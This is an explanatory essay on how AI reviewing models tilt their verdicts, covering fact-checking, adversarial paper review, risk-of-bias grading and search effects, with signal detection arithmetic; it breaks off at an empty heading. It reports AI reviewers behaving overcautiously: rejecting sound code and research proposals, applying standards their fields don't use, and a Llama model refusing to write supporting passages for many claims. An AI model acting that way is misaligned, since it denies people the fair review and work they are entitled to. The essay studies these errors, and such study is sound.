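# How AI reviewers tilt their verdicts: fact-checking, adversarial review and self-review

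## What a reviewing model decides and how its tilt is measured

A reviewing model is a large language model asked to judge existing work, such as a scientific paper, a program, a factual claim, or another model's answer. It returns a score or a verdict ("sound" or "flawed", "supported" or "refuted"), usually with reasons. It can err by rejecting good work or by passing bad work, and it has a tilt if its errors run systematically in one of these directions.

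*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, sorts reviewing models by their input (one item, a pair or a longer list) and their output (a score, a ranking or a selection). A tilt towards rejection or acceptance is easiest to see when the reviewer must pass or fail one item at a time. When it chooses between a pair, one item wins however harsh the reviewer is.

### The three roles

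A fact-checking reviewer judges claims, usually with a search tool. The most public example is Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. A user who doubts a post replies "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers underneath, typically within seconds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such queries from January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 answered posts in their final sample, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge the rest.

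An adversarial reviewer is told to find faults in the work or to refute it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave three models the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with any source code, and asked for at most five criticisms per paper. In reviewing a paper on molecular simulation, one model objected that the paper's program passes a matrix to a standard equation solver without checking whether the matrix is nearly singular, in which case the calculation can fail. The model cited a sentence from the paper, a few lines of the code and a warning from the solver's documentation.

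In self-review, a model judges text that it, or another copy of it, produced. For example, OpenAI's programming system Codex both writes and reviews code, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) states that the writer and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. A model told to find faults in its own draft is both a self-reviewer and an adversarial reviewer, and these two roles may push its verdict in opposite directions.

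AI models already do a large volume of reviewing. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025.

### From material to verdict

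Whatever the subject, a reviewing model receives material, instructions and sometimes tools, applies a standard to the material, and returns a verdict with reasons. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses about the simplest version of this setup. The model receives a written specification for a piece of digital hardware and one module of code that should meet it, with instructions to judge the module but not repair it, and no tools. It returns "correct", "buggy" or an abstention, with a confidence figure and a short reason. Each of the 114 designs exists in two versions, one that passes simulation and one that fails, and the model sees only one version at a time.

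AAAI, a large AI conference, ran a multi-step AI review on all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 edition. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how software converts each PDF into marked-up text and gives the model both versions. The model then works through separate prompts on the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run Python code when it checks evaluations and correctness, and search the web when it assesses significance. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revises it. The organisers left out scores and recommendations, so people still decided which papers to accept.

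A tilt can enter at any of these steps, beginning with the choice of model. Mahmud gave 12 models the same task, and they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct modules. Models can also err in opposite directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models judge whether answers respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. These error counts depend partly on how many violations the test contains, but that can't easily explain why models judging the same task erred in opposite directions.

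How the material is presented also affects the verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations against a pool of customer reviews. In half the trials, each review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. The labels alone cut the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected from 96% to 65% when the recommendation came with the study's longest written account of how the assistant had checked it.

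A reviewing model's instructions set the standard for its verdicts. A claim with one false part out of three is refuted if the rule is that any false part makes the whole claim false, but it might be rated mixed under a looser rule. Worked examples in the prompt can also shift the standard, even without a stated rule. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples with mostly favourable verdicts led the judge to accept 86.0% of answers on one question set, 29.5 points above the human consensus. Mostly unfavourable examples kept the acceptance rate within 1.5 points of that consensus, so testing only those examples would have missed the problem.

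Search tools can also tilt a fact-checker's verdict, since it can weigh only what its search returns. The layout of the output matters too. Mahmud's default format put the verdict before the reason. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average in three models. Adding an instruction to trace the logic step by step brought the gain to between 11 and 16 points, mostly through fewer rejections of correct code. In 15 responses in the default format, a model gave a verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion.

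Letting models abstain adds a complication. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models the same evidence on 300 claims. A 9-billion-parameter model got 186 right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156. The larger model abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

### Two error rates and a threshold

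The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer calls flawed, and the false acceptance rate is the share of flawed items that it calls sound. The 12 models in Mahmud's study each reviewed 114 correct and 114 buggy modules. Together they made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances, for rates of about 24% and 4%.

Papers use different terms and definitions for reviewer errors, so a reader comparing them has to check what each one counts. In *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on research proposals, a "false positive" is a flawed proposal that the model approved. For Chen and colleagues, a "false alarm" is a correct recommendation that the model rejected. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false. This rate can rise even as the reviewer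 improves. A prompt change cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

A reviewer's two error rates depend on its threshold and its discrimination. The threshold is how strong the signs of a flaw must be before the reviewer rejects an item. Discrimination is how well the reviewer separates sound items from flawed ones, regardless of its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but also rejects more sound work, so reducing both error rates at once requires better discrimination.

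Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound items. Reviewer A accepts 2 flawed items and rejects 18 sound ones, while Reviewer B accepts 18 flawed items and rejects 2 sound ones. Each makes 20 errors in 200 verdicts, so both are 90% accurate, even though A errs mostly by rejecting sound items and B mostly by accepting flawed ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used in experiments on perception, puts numbers on the difference. Imagine that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw. Sound items scatter around a low value and flawed items around a higher one, in two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer rejects everything above its threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of discrimination. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative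 to the midpoint between the curves. Write H for the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects and F for the share of sound items that it rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard estimators:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.18) is about −0.92.

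| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items accepted, of 100 | 2 | 18 |
| Sound items rejected, of 100 | 18 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| z(H) | 2.05 | 0.92 |
| z(F) | −0.92 | −2.05 |
| d′ | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| c | −0.57 | +0.57 |

A and B see the difference between sound and flawed work equally well. With rejection as the positive call, a negative c means a lean towards rejecting and a positive c a lean towards accepting. (In papers that treat acceptance as the positive call, the signs swap.)

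The same arithmetic works for real reviewers. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar accuracy, at 69.7% and 66.2%, but different patterns of error. GPT-4.1 accepted 1.8% of buggy modules and rejected 58.8% of correct ones, for a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −1.2. Llama accepted 26.3% and rejected 41.2%, for a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about −0.2. GPT-4.1's main problem was its threshold, while Llama's was telling good modules from bad. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, a threshold at the midpoint would raise GPT-4.1's accuracy to roughly 83% and leave Llama's at about 67%.

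A threshold away from the midpoint is not necessarily a mistake. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust their threshold to the payoffs of hits and false alarms, and developers of code reviewers do this on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their deployed reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. But they consider over-sensitivity acceptable in the automatic checks they use while training a code-writing model. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, attaching a detailed account of the assistant's checking to each recommendation cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. They calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, this trade is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen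 times as harmful as a false alarm. Whether it is worthwhile in practice also depends on how rare flaws are.

### Noise, skill and confidence

An inconsistent reviewer gives different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next. If its errors fall equally on both sides, there is no tilt, and a majority vote over several runs removes many of them. Pavlíček and colleagues had their 9-billion-parameter judge read each packet of evidence five times in shuffled order, and the majority verdict was right on 196 claims instead of 186. Mahmud took five samples per item from each of three models, but the majority verdict was no more accurate than a single one because the models repeated their mistakes. The five samples agreed unanimously on 93–94% of items.

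A reviewer that lacks skill has a low d′. Low skill often occurs together with a tilt, and then changing the instruction mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. Ho and colleagues asked 12 models to judge 1,099 research proposals, labelled sound or flawed from conference referees' soundness scores. Under a standard prompt, the models on average accepted 74.0% of the flawed proposals and rejected 8.2% of the sound ones. Under a stricter prompt, which instructed them to assume low soundness unless the idea and design were clearly strong, false acceptance fell to 19.9% and false rejection rose to 63.8%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt. Putting the averages into the formulas gives a c of about +1.0 under the standard prompt and −0.6 under the stricter one, while d′ falls from about 0.7 to 0.5. These figures are rough because they come from averages over different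 models, but they show a large shift in the threshold with no improvement in discrimination.

Confidence calibration is separate from tilt. A reviewer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Reviewer A could be well calibrated and keep its tilt. It rejects 116 items, 98 of them correctly, and accepts 84, 82 of them correctly. If it stated 84% confidence in every rejection and 98% in every acceptance, its confidence would be accurate, but it would still reject nine times as many sound items as B. Conversely, a reviewer with its threshold at the midpoint can be very overconfident.

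Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, objects to the usual summary measures of calibration error because they mix discrimination with a general tendency towards confidence or caution. Cacioli also tested whether changing temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, would move only the threshold, but it changed discrimination as well.

Stated confidence can still be useful if it drops when the reviewer is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 27B reported 15.7 points less confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it rightly accepted one. For Qwen3-Next 80B, the model most prone to false rejection, the gap was half a point, too small to filter out its errors by confidence.

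### How accuracy and agreement conceal a tilt

Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it depends on the mix of sound and flawed items in the test. On 180 sound and 20 flawed items, reviewer A would score about 84% and reviewer B about 96%. On 20 sound and 180 flawed items, the same reviewers would swap scores. A reviewer that accepted everything would reach 90% on the first set. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites an example of this problem in practice from Jain and colleagues (2025), in which judges recognised fewer than a quarter of the bad outputs, but their accuracy was inflated because bad outputs were scarce.

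A fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous. As the accounts of the assistant's checking grew more elaborate in the trials without labels, accuracy across the five models of Chen and colleagues dropped from 80% to 70%. It looks as if the reviewers had become less able. But d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7 while c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, and the authors attribute the whole drop to the threshold. I would be a little more cautious than that

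The models caught almost every planted error in all conditions. At a catch rate of 100%, z is infinite, so d′ must be calculated with a conventional correction, and the evidence that discrimination held depends on a handful of misses.

A reviewer's errors also distort the share of items it passes, which developers often report as the quality of the system under test. The direction of the distortion depends on how many of the system's answers are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of a system's answers are right, this judge passes 60% of all its answers and so overrates the system. If 90% are right, it passes 84% and underrates the system.

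Measures of agreement with people can also miss a tilt. According to figures that Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. These rates are close, but they don't show whether Grok mostly erred by believing claims too readily or by doubting them too much. Similarly, a model's scores can correlate perfectly with people's scores even if the model marks every item one point lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this offset separately for that reason, and points to earlier work in which language models graded essays lower than human markers did.

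Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. Kim and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. A model could agree with a committee as often as another committee does, even if nearly all its disagreements were rejections of papers the committee accepted.

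## Why reviewers ask for randomised trials and other general standards of proof

A reviewing model can reject sound work by applying a standard that doesn't suit that kind of work. The best-known standard is the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers decide by chance who gets a treatment. Chance makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a difference between them afterwards is good evidence that the treatment caused it. Other general standards include large samples, tests on new populations, and enough published detail for an outsider to reproduce the result. These standards are good advice in most fields, but researchers can't run randomised trials on galaxies or wars, and it would be unethical to run one that exposed people to a suspected poison.

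### Where the habit may come from

AI reviewers may ask for randomised trials and other general standards of proof because of the text they learn from. Methods textbooks rank randomised trials above observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without deciding who gets what. Journal checklists include questions about sample sizes and shared data. What is feasible in a particular field appears in print less often, because specialists learn it from colleagues and see little need to write it down. A model trained on this text would learn the rules much better than their exceptions. A developer who then puts a checklist in the prompt strengthens this tendency, because the model applies the checklist to every paper.

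Kim and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which scientists found models applying general standards that the scientists' own fields do not use. The explanation that this tendency comes from training text is still a conjecture. Testing it would require training similar models on different text and comparing their reviews, which Kim and colleagues did not do.

The prompt could also explain why AI reviewers ask for general standards of proof. Kim and colleagues gave their AI reviewers, word for word, the six criteria that the *Nature* journals use for peer review. One criterion is whether the reporting is detailed and transparent enough "to enable reproducing the results", so a model that criticises a paper's reproducibility may be following its instructions. When GPT-5.2 questioned the statistical rigour of a machine-learning paper, one expert in the study thought the *Nature* guideline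 might be the reason, and added that machine-learning researchers don't care so much about such rigour these days. Since every model received the same criteria for every paper, the study can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

### What scientists made of the demands

Earlier tests mostly measured whether a model's verdict on a paper matched the human one. Kim and colleagues instead assessed the quality of each criticism. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of the 82 papers, each working within their own subfield. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

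The ratings had three steps. The scientist first decided whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated, and marked it incorrect if there was any doubt. The scientist then scored the significance of each correct criticism from 0 (better left out of the review) to 2 (would meaningfully improve the paper). If it scored at least 1, the scientist decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper to compare with the models.

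| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct points tended to be more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat that reviewer by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models did not differ significantly from the reviewer.

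The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the models were limited to their five most significant criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, including minor ones. Kim and colleagues regard the cap as a stricter standard for the models. It may also have helped the models, because a human reviewer who kept only the five best points would probably score higher on significance too.

On average, then, these models did not nitpick. Their problems with standards appear in the optional comments that scientists wrote alongside their ratings. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments on the models' weaknesses into 16 categories. The largest, with 54 comments, covers criticisms that missed the norms of the field. The next, with 46, covers demands that were too harsh, unrealistic or outside the paper's scope.

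Their leading example of a missed norm is a particle-physics paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN. GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the measurement because the authors had fixed parts of their analysis using simulations and had not published the resulting values. It asked for a table of the values and a machine-readable version of the statistical model. The expert agreed that the paper lacked these things but called the criticism irrelevant, explaining that CERN keeps them internally and that nobody expects authors to share them, except in special cases.

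Ecology and optics provide similar examples. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on farming and biodiversity made global projections from models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. An ecologist replied that the AI did not understand how hard ecology is, and that 36% is impressive. GPT-5.2 asked an optics group to describe its full fitting procedure and share its scripts. An expert asked, "What else could authors do?", pointing out that the group had already provided its datasets and averaged repeated measurements.

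AI reviewers sometimes judged older work by later standards. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted one of the first discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope based partly on papers from 2025, which the original reviewers could not have read.

In medicine and neuroscience, the demands closest to asking for a trial are those for control groups and patient data. One expert told Claude Opus 4.5 that researchers can't obtain data from inside the skulls of healthy controls because an ethics committee would not approve it. Another of the model's criticisms was that a brain-imaging study of psychiatric disorders used maps of gene activity from healthy donors. The expert accepted the point but thought the authors could do nothing about it. Kim and colleagues add that no such maps exist for patients. Another expert defended biomedical engineering papers that the models had judged by clinical standards, arguing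 that tests on healthy volunteers are enough to show that a device works in principle.

None of the experts' comments in these two categories describes a reviewer asking for a randomised trial. The sample had few papers that might prompt such a request. Only 14 of the 82 came from the health sciences, and none came from the social sciences, where researchers can randomise some things (a cash grant, a reminder letter) but not others (a recession).

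### Severity, accuracy and how often it happens

In many of these cases, the expert agreed that the model's criticism was factually correct but didn't consider the gap a serious flaw. One expert wrote "It is harsh, but correct" about GPT-5.2's request for tighter limits on a claim about bacterial communities. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a misplaced threshold for what counts as serious than poor discrimination.

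The 37 comments in the third-largest category are more clearly wrong, because they describe something as missing when the paper contains it. One comment from Claude Opus 4.5 was that a study of future air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper set out a correction for it, with an equation. A more lenient threshold would do little to prevent such errors, because they come from failing to take in the methods section.

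The correctness scores are therefore a poor guide to overstrict standards. In their introduction, Kim and colleagues blame most of the incorrect criticisms on three weaknesses, including a weak grasp of field conventions and an overly critical stance. But in their detailed analysis, they describe the criticisms that missed field norms as usually accurate in content but wrong in severity. The experts also agreed with each other least about severity. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60%.

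It is unclear how common the problem is. The two categories contain 100 comments, equal to about 7% of the roughly 1,400 ratings of AI criticisms. Comments were optional, so the true share could be higher. There is no comparable count for human reviewers, who sometimes make the same mistake. One expert who found GPT-5.2 too harsh noted that a human reviewer had made a similar complaint.

The models also did some of their best work by applying general standards. Experts praised the models' statistical and methodological rigour in 45 comments. One model read the code behind a supposedly wireless sensor and found that the sensor took about 2 readings a second, not the 800 the paper claimed. A reviewer that deferred to a field's usual practice would miss some problems of this kind, especially if that practice was careless.

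### How strictly models grade trials that exist

Medicine offers a more direct comparison with people, because reviewers there routinely grade randomised trials. Before they pool the results of several trials, they rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The usual tool is RoB 2, from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, the measurement of outcomes and selective reporting. Reviewers rate each area, and the trial as a whole, as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

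In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 rated the risk of bias in 50 trials. Three of the paper's authors rated the same trials without seeing the ratings in the published reviews the trials came from. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings of 100 trials with published human ratings. *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers* (Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised version of GPT-4 from February 2024 on 36 trials of public-health programmes.

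| Study | Model | Trials | Rated high risk by model | Rated high risk by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50 | 34% | 22% (authors' panel), 12% (original reviewers) |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3 | 100 | 29% | 20% |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | DeepSeek v3 | 100 | 26% | 20% |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Grok 3 | 100 | 13% | 20% |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 100 | 2% | 20% |
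| Di Pumpo and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 36 | 14% | 25% |

(The shares for the 100 trials follow from the error rates and predictive values that Nyrhi and colleagues report.)

In three of the six rows, the model condemned more trials than people did, and in the other three it condemned fewer. OpenAI's o3 was stricter than people in both of its tests, but its difference from the authors' panel in the first test was not statistically significant. The leniency that Di Pumpo and colleagues found was not significant either. All of these models are well behind the current ones.

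The results are different at the border between low risk and some concerns. Nyrhi and colleagues report that most of their models found at least some concerns in the majority of trials, and that all four leaned towards the two worse overall ratings. Missing information could have explained this, because the models had failed to find the trials' published protocols, even after identifying the right registration numbers, and a reviewer without the protocol can't easily rule out selective reporting. The researchers therefore used the human rating for selective reporting wherever a protocol was missing and recalculated the overall ratings, but o3's agreement with people stayed close to chance. They concluded that the models were mostly just too strict.

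Whether o3 looks too strict, however, depends on which people set the standard. In Gandhi and colleagues' trial-by-trial ratings, the original reviewers rated 28 of the 50 trials as low risk, the authors' panel rated 15 as low risk, and o3 rated 12. So o3 looks much stricter than the original reviewers but only slightly stricter than the panel, whose count was far closer to o3's than to the original reviewers'.

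Papers in this literature use "conservative" in opposite senses. Gandhi and colleagues call o3 conservative because it rated more trials as high risk. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, see a conservative tendency in o3-mini because it was slow to identify high risk. They had the model rate 29 trials twice in each of the five areas and compared the results with Cochrane's ratings. But their counts show that the model was stricter than the Cochrane reviewers in both runs. It found problems in 46 of 145 ratings the first time and 38 the second, while the Cochrane reviewers found problems in 31.

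In the first run, o3-mini flagged problems in 27 of the 114 ratings where Cochrane found none, a false rejection rate of 24%. It also missed 12 of the 31 problems Cochrane found, a false acceptance rate of 39%. A model can therefore flag more problems than human reviewers do and still miss many of the ones they find. Lai and colleagues found that in 55 of the 74 disagreements across both runs, the model had picked out the same facts as the Cochrane reviewers but judged them differently. In the other 19, it had extracted different information from the trial report.

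Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their tool was lenient. Developers train models to avoid offensive or discriminatory output, which might make the models less likely to criticise anything, or the tool may have favoured the middle option when the right rating was unclear. Their data fit the second explanation slightly better, because across all its ratings the tool used both "high risk" and "low risk" less often than the researchers did.

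### When models draw the conclusions themselves

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, found that models are not cautious when they summarise weak evidence, which suggests that they haven't simply learned to distrust it. They turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, each asking whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. They gave 24 models the studies behind each finding, as abstracts or full texts, and checked whether the models reached the same conclusion as the Cochrane review.

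DeepSeek V3, the strongest model in the test, did so 62.4% of the time. Accuracy was lower when the Cochrane authors were less certain of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings.

Nyrhi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3, which rated more trials as high risk than people did. So the same model can be too harsh when it grades studies and too trusting when it summarises them. This may be because a bias tool makes the model check for possible flaws one by one, while a question about which treatment works better encourages a definite answer. Whatever the reason, the difference makes it hard to believe that models apply one fixed standard of proof to every task.

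Neither kind of test measures how often a model's reviews include requests for a trial that nobody has run. In the risk-of-bias studies every item is already a randomised trial, and Polzak and colleagues asked for conclusions rather than criticisms. Measuring these requests would require matched papers that make the same claim with the same size of effect, some based on trials and some on observational data. A trial would be feasible for half the topics and infeasible for the other half. If the requests are equally common in both halves, feasibility isn't affecting them. Repeating the experiment without a checklist in the prompt would show how many of the requests result from the instructions.

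### How medicine rates evidence without trials

Whether such a demand is a mistake depends on what a trial would add. Reviewers in medicine widely use a procedure called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to judge this, rating their certainty about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate all the evidence on an outcome together, so one paper's lack of a trial doesn't determine the rating by itself.

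Reviewers first rate evidence from randomised trials as high and evidence from observational studies as low. They then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, evidence that only indirectly fits the question, imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large. As a rule of thumb, they can raise it one level if an exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk by a factor of five or more. They can also raise it if more exposure goes with more of the outcome (a dose-response pattern), or if the remaining biases would probably have hidden the effect, so the true effect is likely at least as large as the measured one.

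In a newer variant, observational evidence also starts with a high rating if reviewers assess it with a strict tool that compares each study with an ideal trial. It is usually marked down straight away, because people who choose an exposure tend to differ from those who don't. The final rating is often the same, but reviewers have to name the actual weakness instead of deducting points for the study design.

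The case of smoking and lung cancer shows that evidence can be strong without a randomised trial. No one has assigned people at random to thirty years of smoking, and no ethics committee would allow it. Researchers have randomised smokers to receive advice on quitting, but many of those smokers carry on and some in the comparison group quit anyway, so these trials are a weak test of smoking's effects. The main evidence is observational. In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began tracking British doctors, and over the following decades the cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of lifelong non-smokers. The rate rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and was lower among those who had quit.

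Under GRADE, this evidence starts with a low rating. An effect of that size can by itself raise the rating two levels, to high, and the dose-response pattern is another reason for confidence.

The obvious objection at the time was that smokers might differ from non-smokers in some other way. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene could incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much such an explanation would have to assume. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, smokers will appear to have a higher risk by a ratio of

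[1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

As long as the factor is more common among smokers, this ratio is smaller than p₁/p₀, however large k is. For example, if 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers had the gene, and it multiplied the risk by 50, smokers would have about 3.7 times the risk of non-smokers, which is still below the limit of 4. To produce a tenfold difference, the gene would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers and raise the risk at least tenfold. It would also have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones and rarer in those who later quit, and nobody had found anything like it.

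### When to ask for a trial

Hidden factors can more easily explain small effects. If an exposure seems to cut a risk by a third, a hidden factor that is only one and a half times as common in one group could be enough. In observational studies, for example, people who got more beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and leafy vegetables, had less lung cancer. But when researchers in Finland randomised about 29,000 male smokers, those who took beta-carotene supplements had 18% more lung cancer than those who didn't. A reviewer would have been right to ask for a trial before anyone recommended the supplements.

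Asking for a randomised trial makes sense when a paper claims that one thing causes another, the effect is small enough for hidden differences to explain, and researchers could assign the treatment ethically and see the outcome within a reasonable time. It makes most sense when people are about to act on the claim. The request is misplaced when the exposure is probably harmful, when nobody can assign it, or when the effect is too large for any plausible hidden factor to explain. It is also misplaced when the paper makes no causal claim, such as when it only describes a pattern or predicts who will fall ill. A reviewer can still ask for causal wording to be removed from such a paper, as one ecologist in the study by Kim and colleagues recommended.

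But the impossibility of a trial doesn't make the existing evidence any stronger. It excuses the authors for not running one, but the claim may still be uncertain. (How far missing evidence should lower belief in a claim depends on how likely that evidence was to turn up if the claim were true.) In the brain-imaging case, the authors could not have used gene maps from patients, so the objection was no reason to reject their paper. A reader who wants to know whether the findings hold for patients should still take the objection seriously.

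The same goes for the particle-physics paper. By the customs of its field, the paper was complete and GPT-5.2 was wrong to treat the missing files as a fault. But GPT-5.2 was right that an outsider could not reproduce the result from the published material. Whether that should count against the paper depends on whether the reviewer's job is to judge if the work meets the standards of its field or how far an outsider can check it. If the prompt asks only for "flaws", the model has to guess which.

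## How search results shape a fact-checker's verdict

A fact-checking reviewer can apply the right standard of proof and still tilt its verdict, because the verdict also depends on which documents its search returns, how much of them it reads and how far it trusts them over what it learned in training. For example, it may accept a claim that is no longer true because the search returned an outdated article, or reject a true claim because the search found nothing.

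### From claim to verdict

AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims with reference verdicts, includes the claim that a Republican politician was part of a company that had to pay 75 million for hospice fraud. The reference verdict is "refuted" because the company was sold in 2004 and the lawsuit came in 2013.

Many systems first split a claim into parts to check separately. A system might split this claim into "the politician was part of the company" and "the company had to pay 75 million for hospice fraud". Neither part mentions the timing, so the system could find support for both and accept a claim that the reference verdict rejects.

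Splitting a claim into parts can also cause false rejections. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true parts, its errors are independent, and it rejects the whole claim if it rejects any part. It will reject 14% of true claims with three parts and 40% of those with ten.

The fact-checker next writes search queries. A search tool looks for text that resembles the query, so a one-sided query tends to bring back one-sided results. HerO, an openly available fact-checking system, has a language model write imaginary fact-check articles about the claim and then searches for real documents that resemble them. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tilted this search on purpose. They told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write passages that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides, and ran the rest of the system as usual on 500 claims.

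The model often refused to write the supporting passages. When told to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, for example, it replied that it couldn't assist. It refused at least once on 94 of the 500 claims when told to support them, but on only 2 when told to refute them. A refusal is useless as a search query, so the search for evidence for these claims was weaker than the search for evidence against them.

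Bakke and Heggelund suspect that this gives such systems a built-in negative tilt. But the model refused on only 5 claims under HerO's ordinary instruction. The problem would mostly affect systems that deliberately search for both sides, as Bakke and Heggelund suggest doing to remedy one-sided evidence.

The search tool then ranks the documents, and the model sees only those near the top. A relevant document can rank too low because it is worded differently from the claim. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) presents a test built from everyday claims about US Supreme Court rulings. For instance, someone might claim that the Court banned school prayer, while the ruling holds that state officials may not compose an official prayer. A standard keyword search placed only 25% of the relevant cases in its top ten results. The best retrieval model that Putta and colleagues trained on such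 claims placed 85% there.

Finally, the model reads the results, either whole pages or only snippets, the short extracts under each link. It weighs them against its memory and picks a verdict from a fixed list. HerO's list has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence.

HerO gave three different verdicts on the hospice claim. The verdict was "not enough evidence" under its ordinary instruction, "conflicting evidence" after the model wrote supporting passages, and "refuted" after the model wrote either refuting or balanced passages. The three top-ranked pieces of evidence were the same in every run except the refuting one, so the differences among the other runs must have come from lower-ranked evidence, the questions HerO generated about it, or chance.

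### Memory, open search and curated evidence

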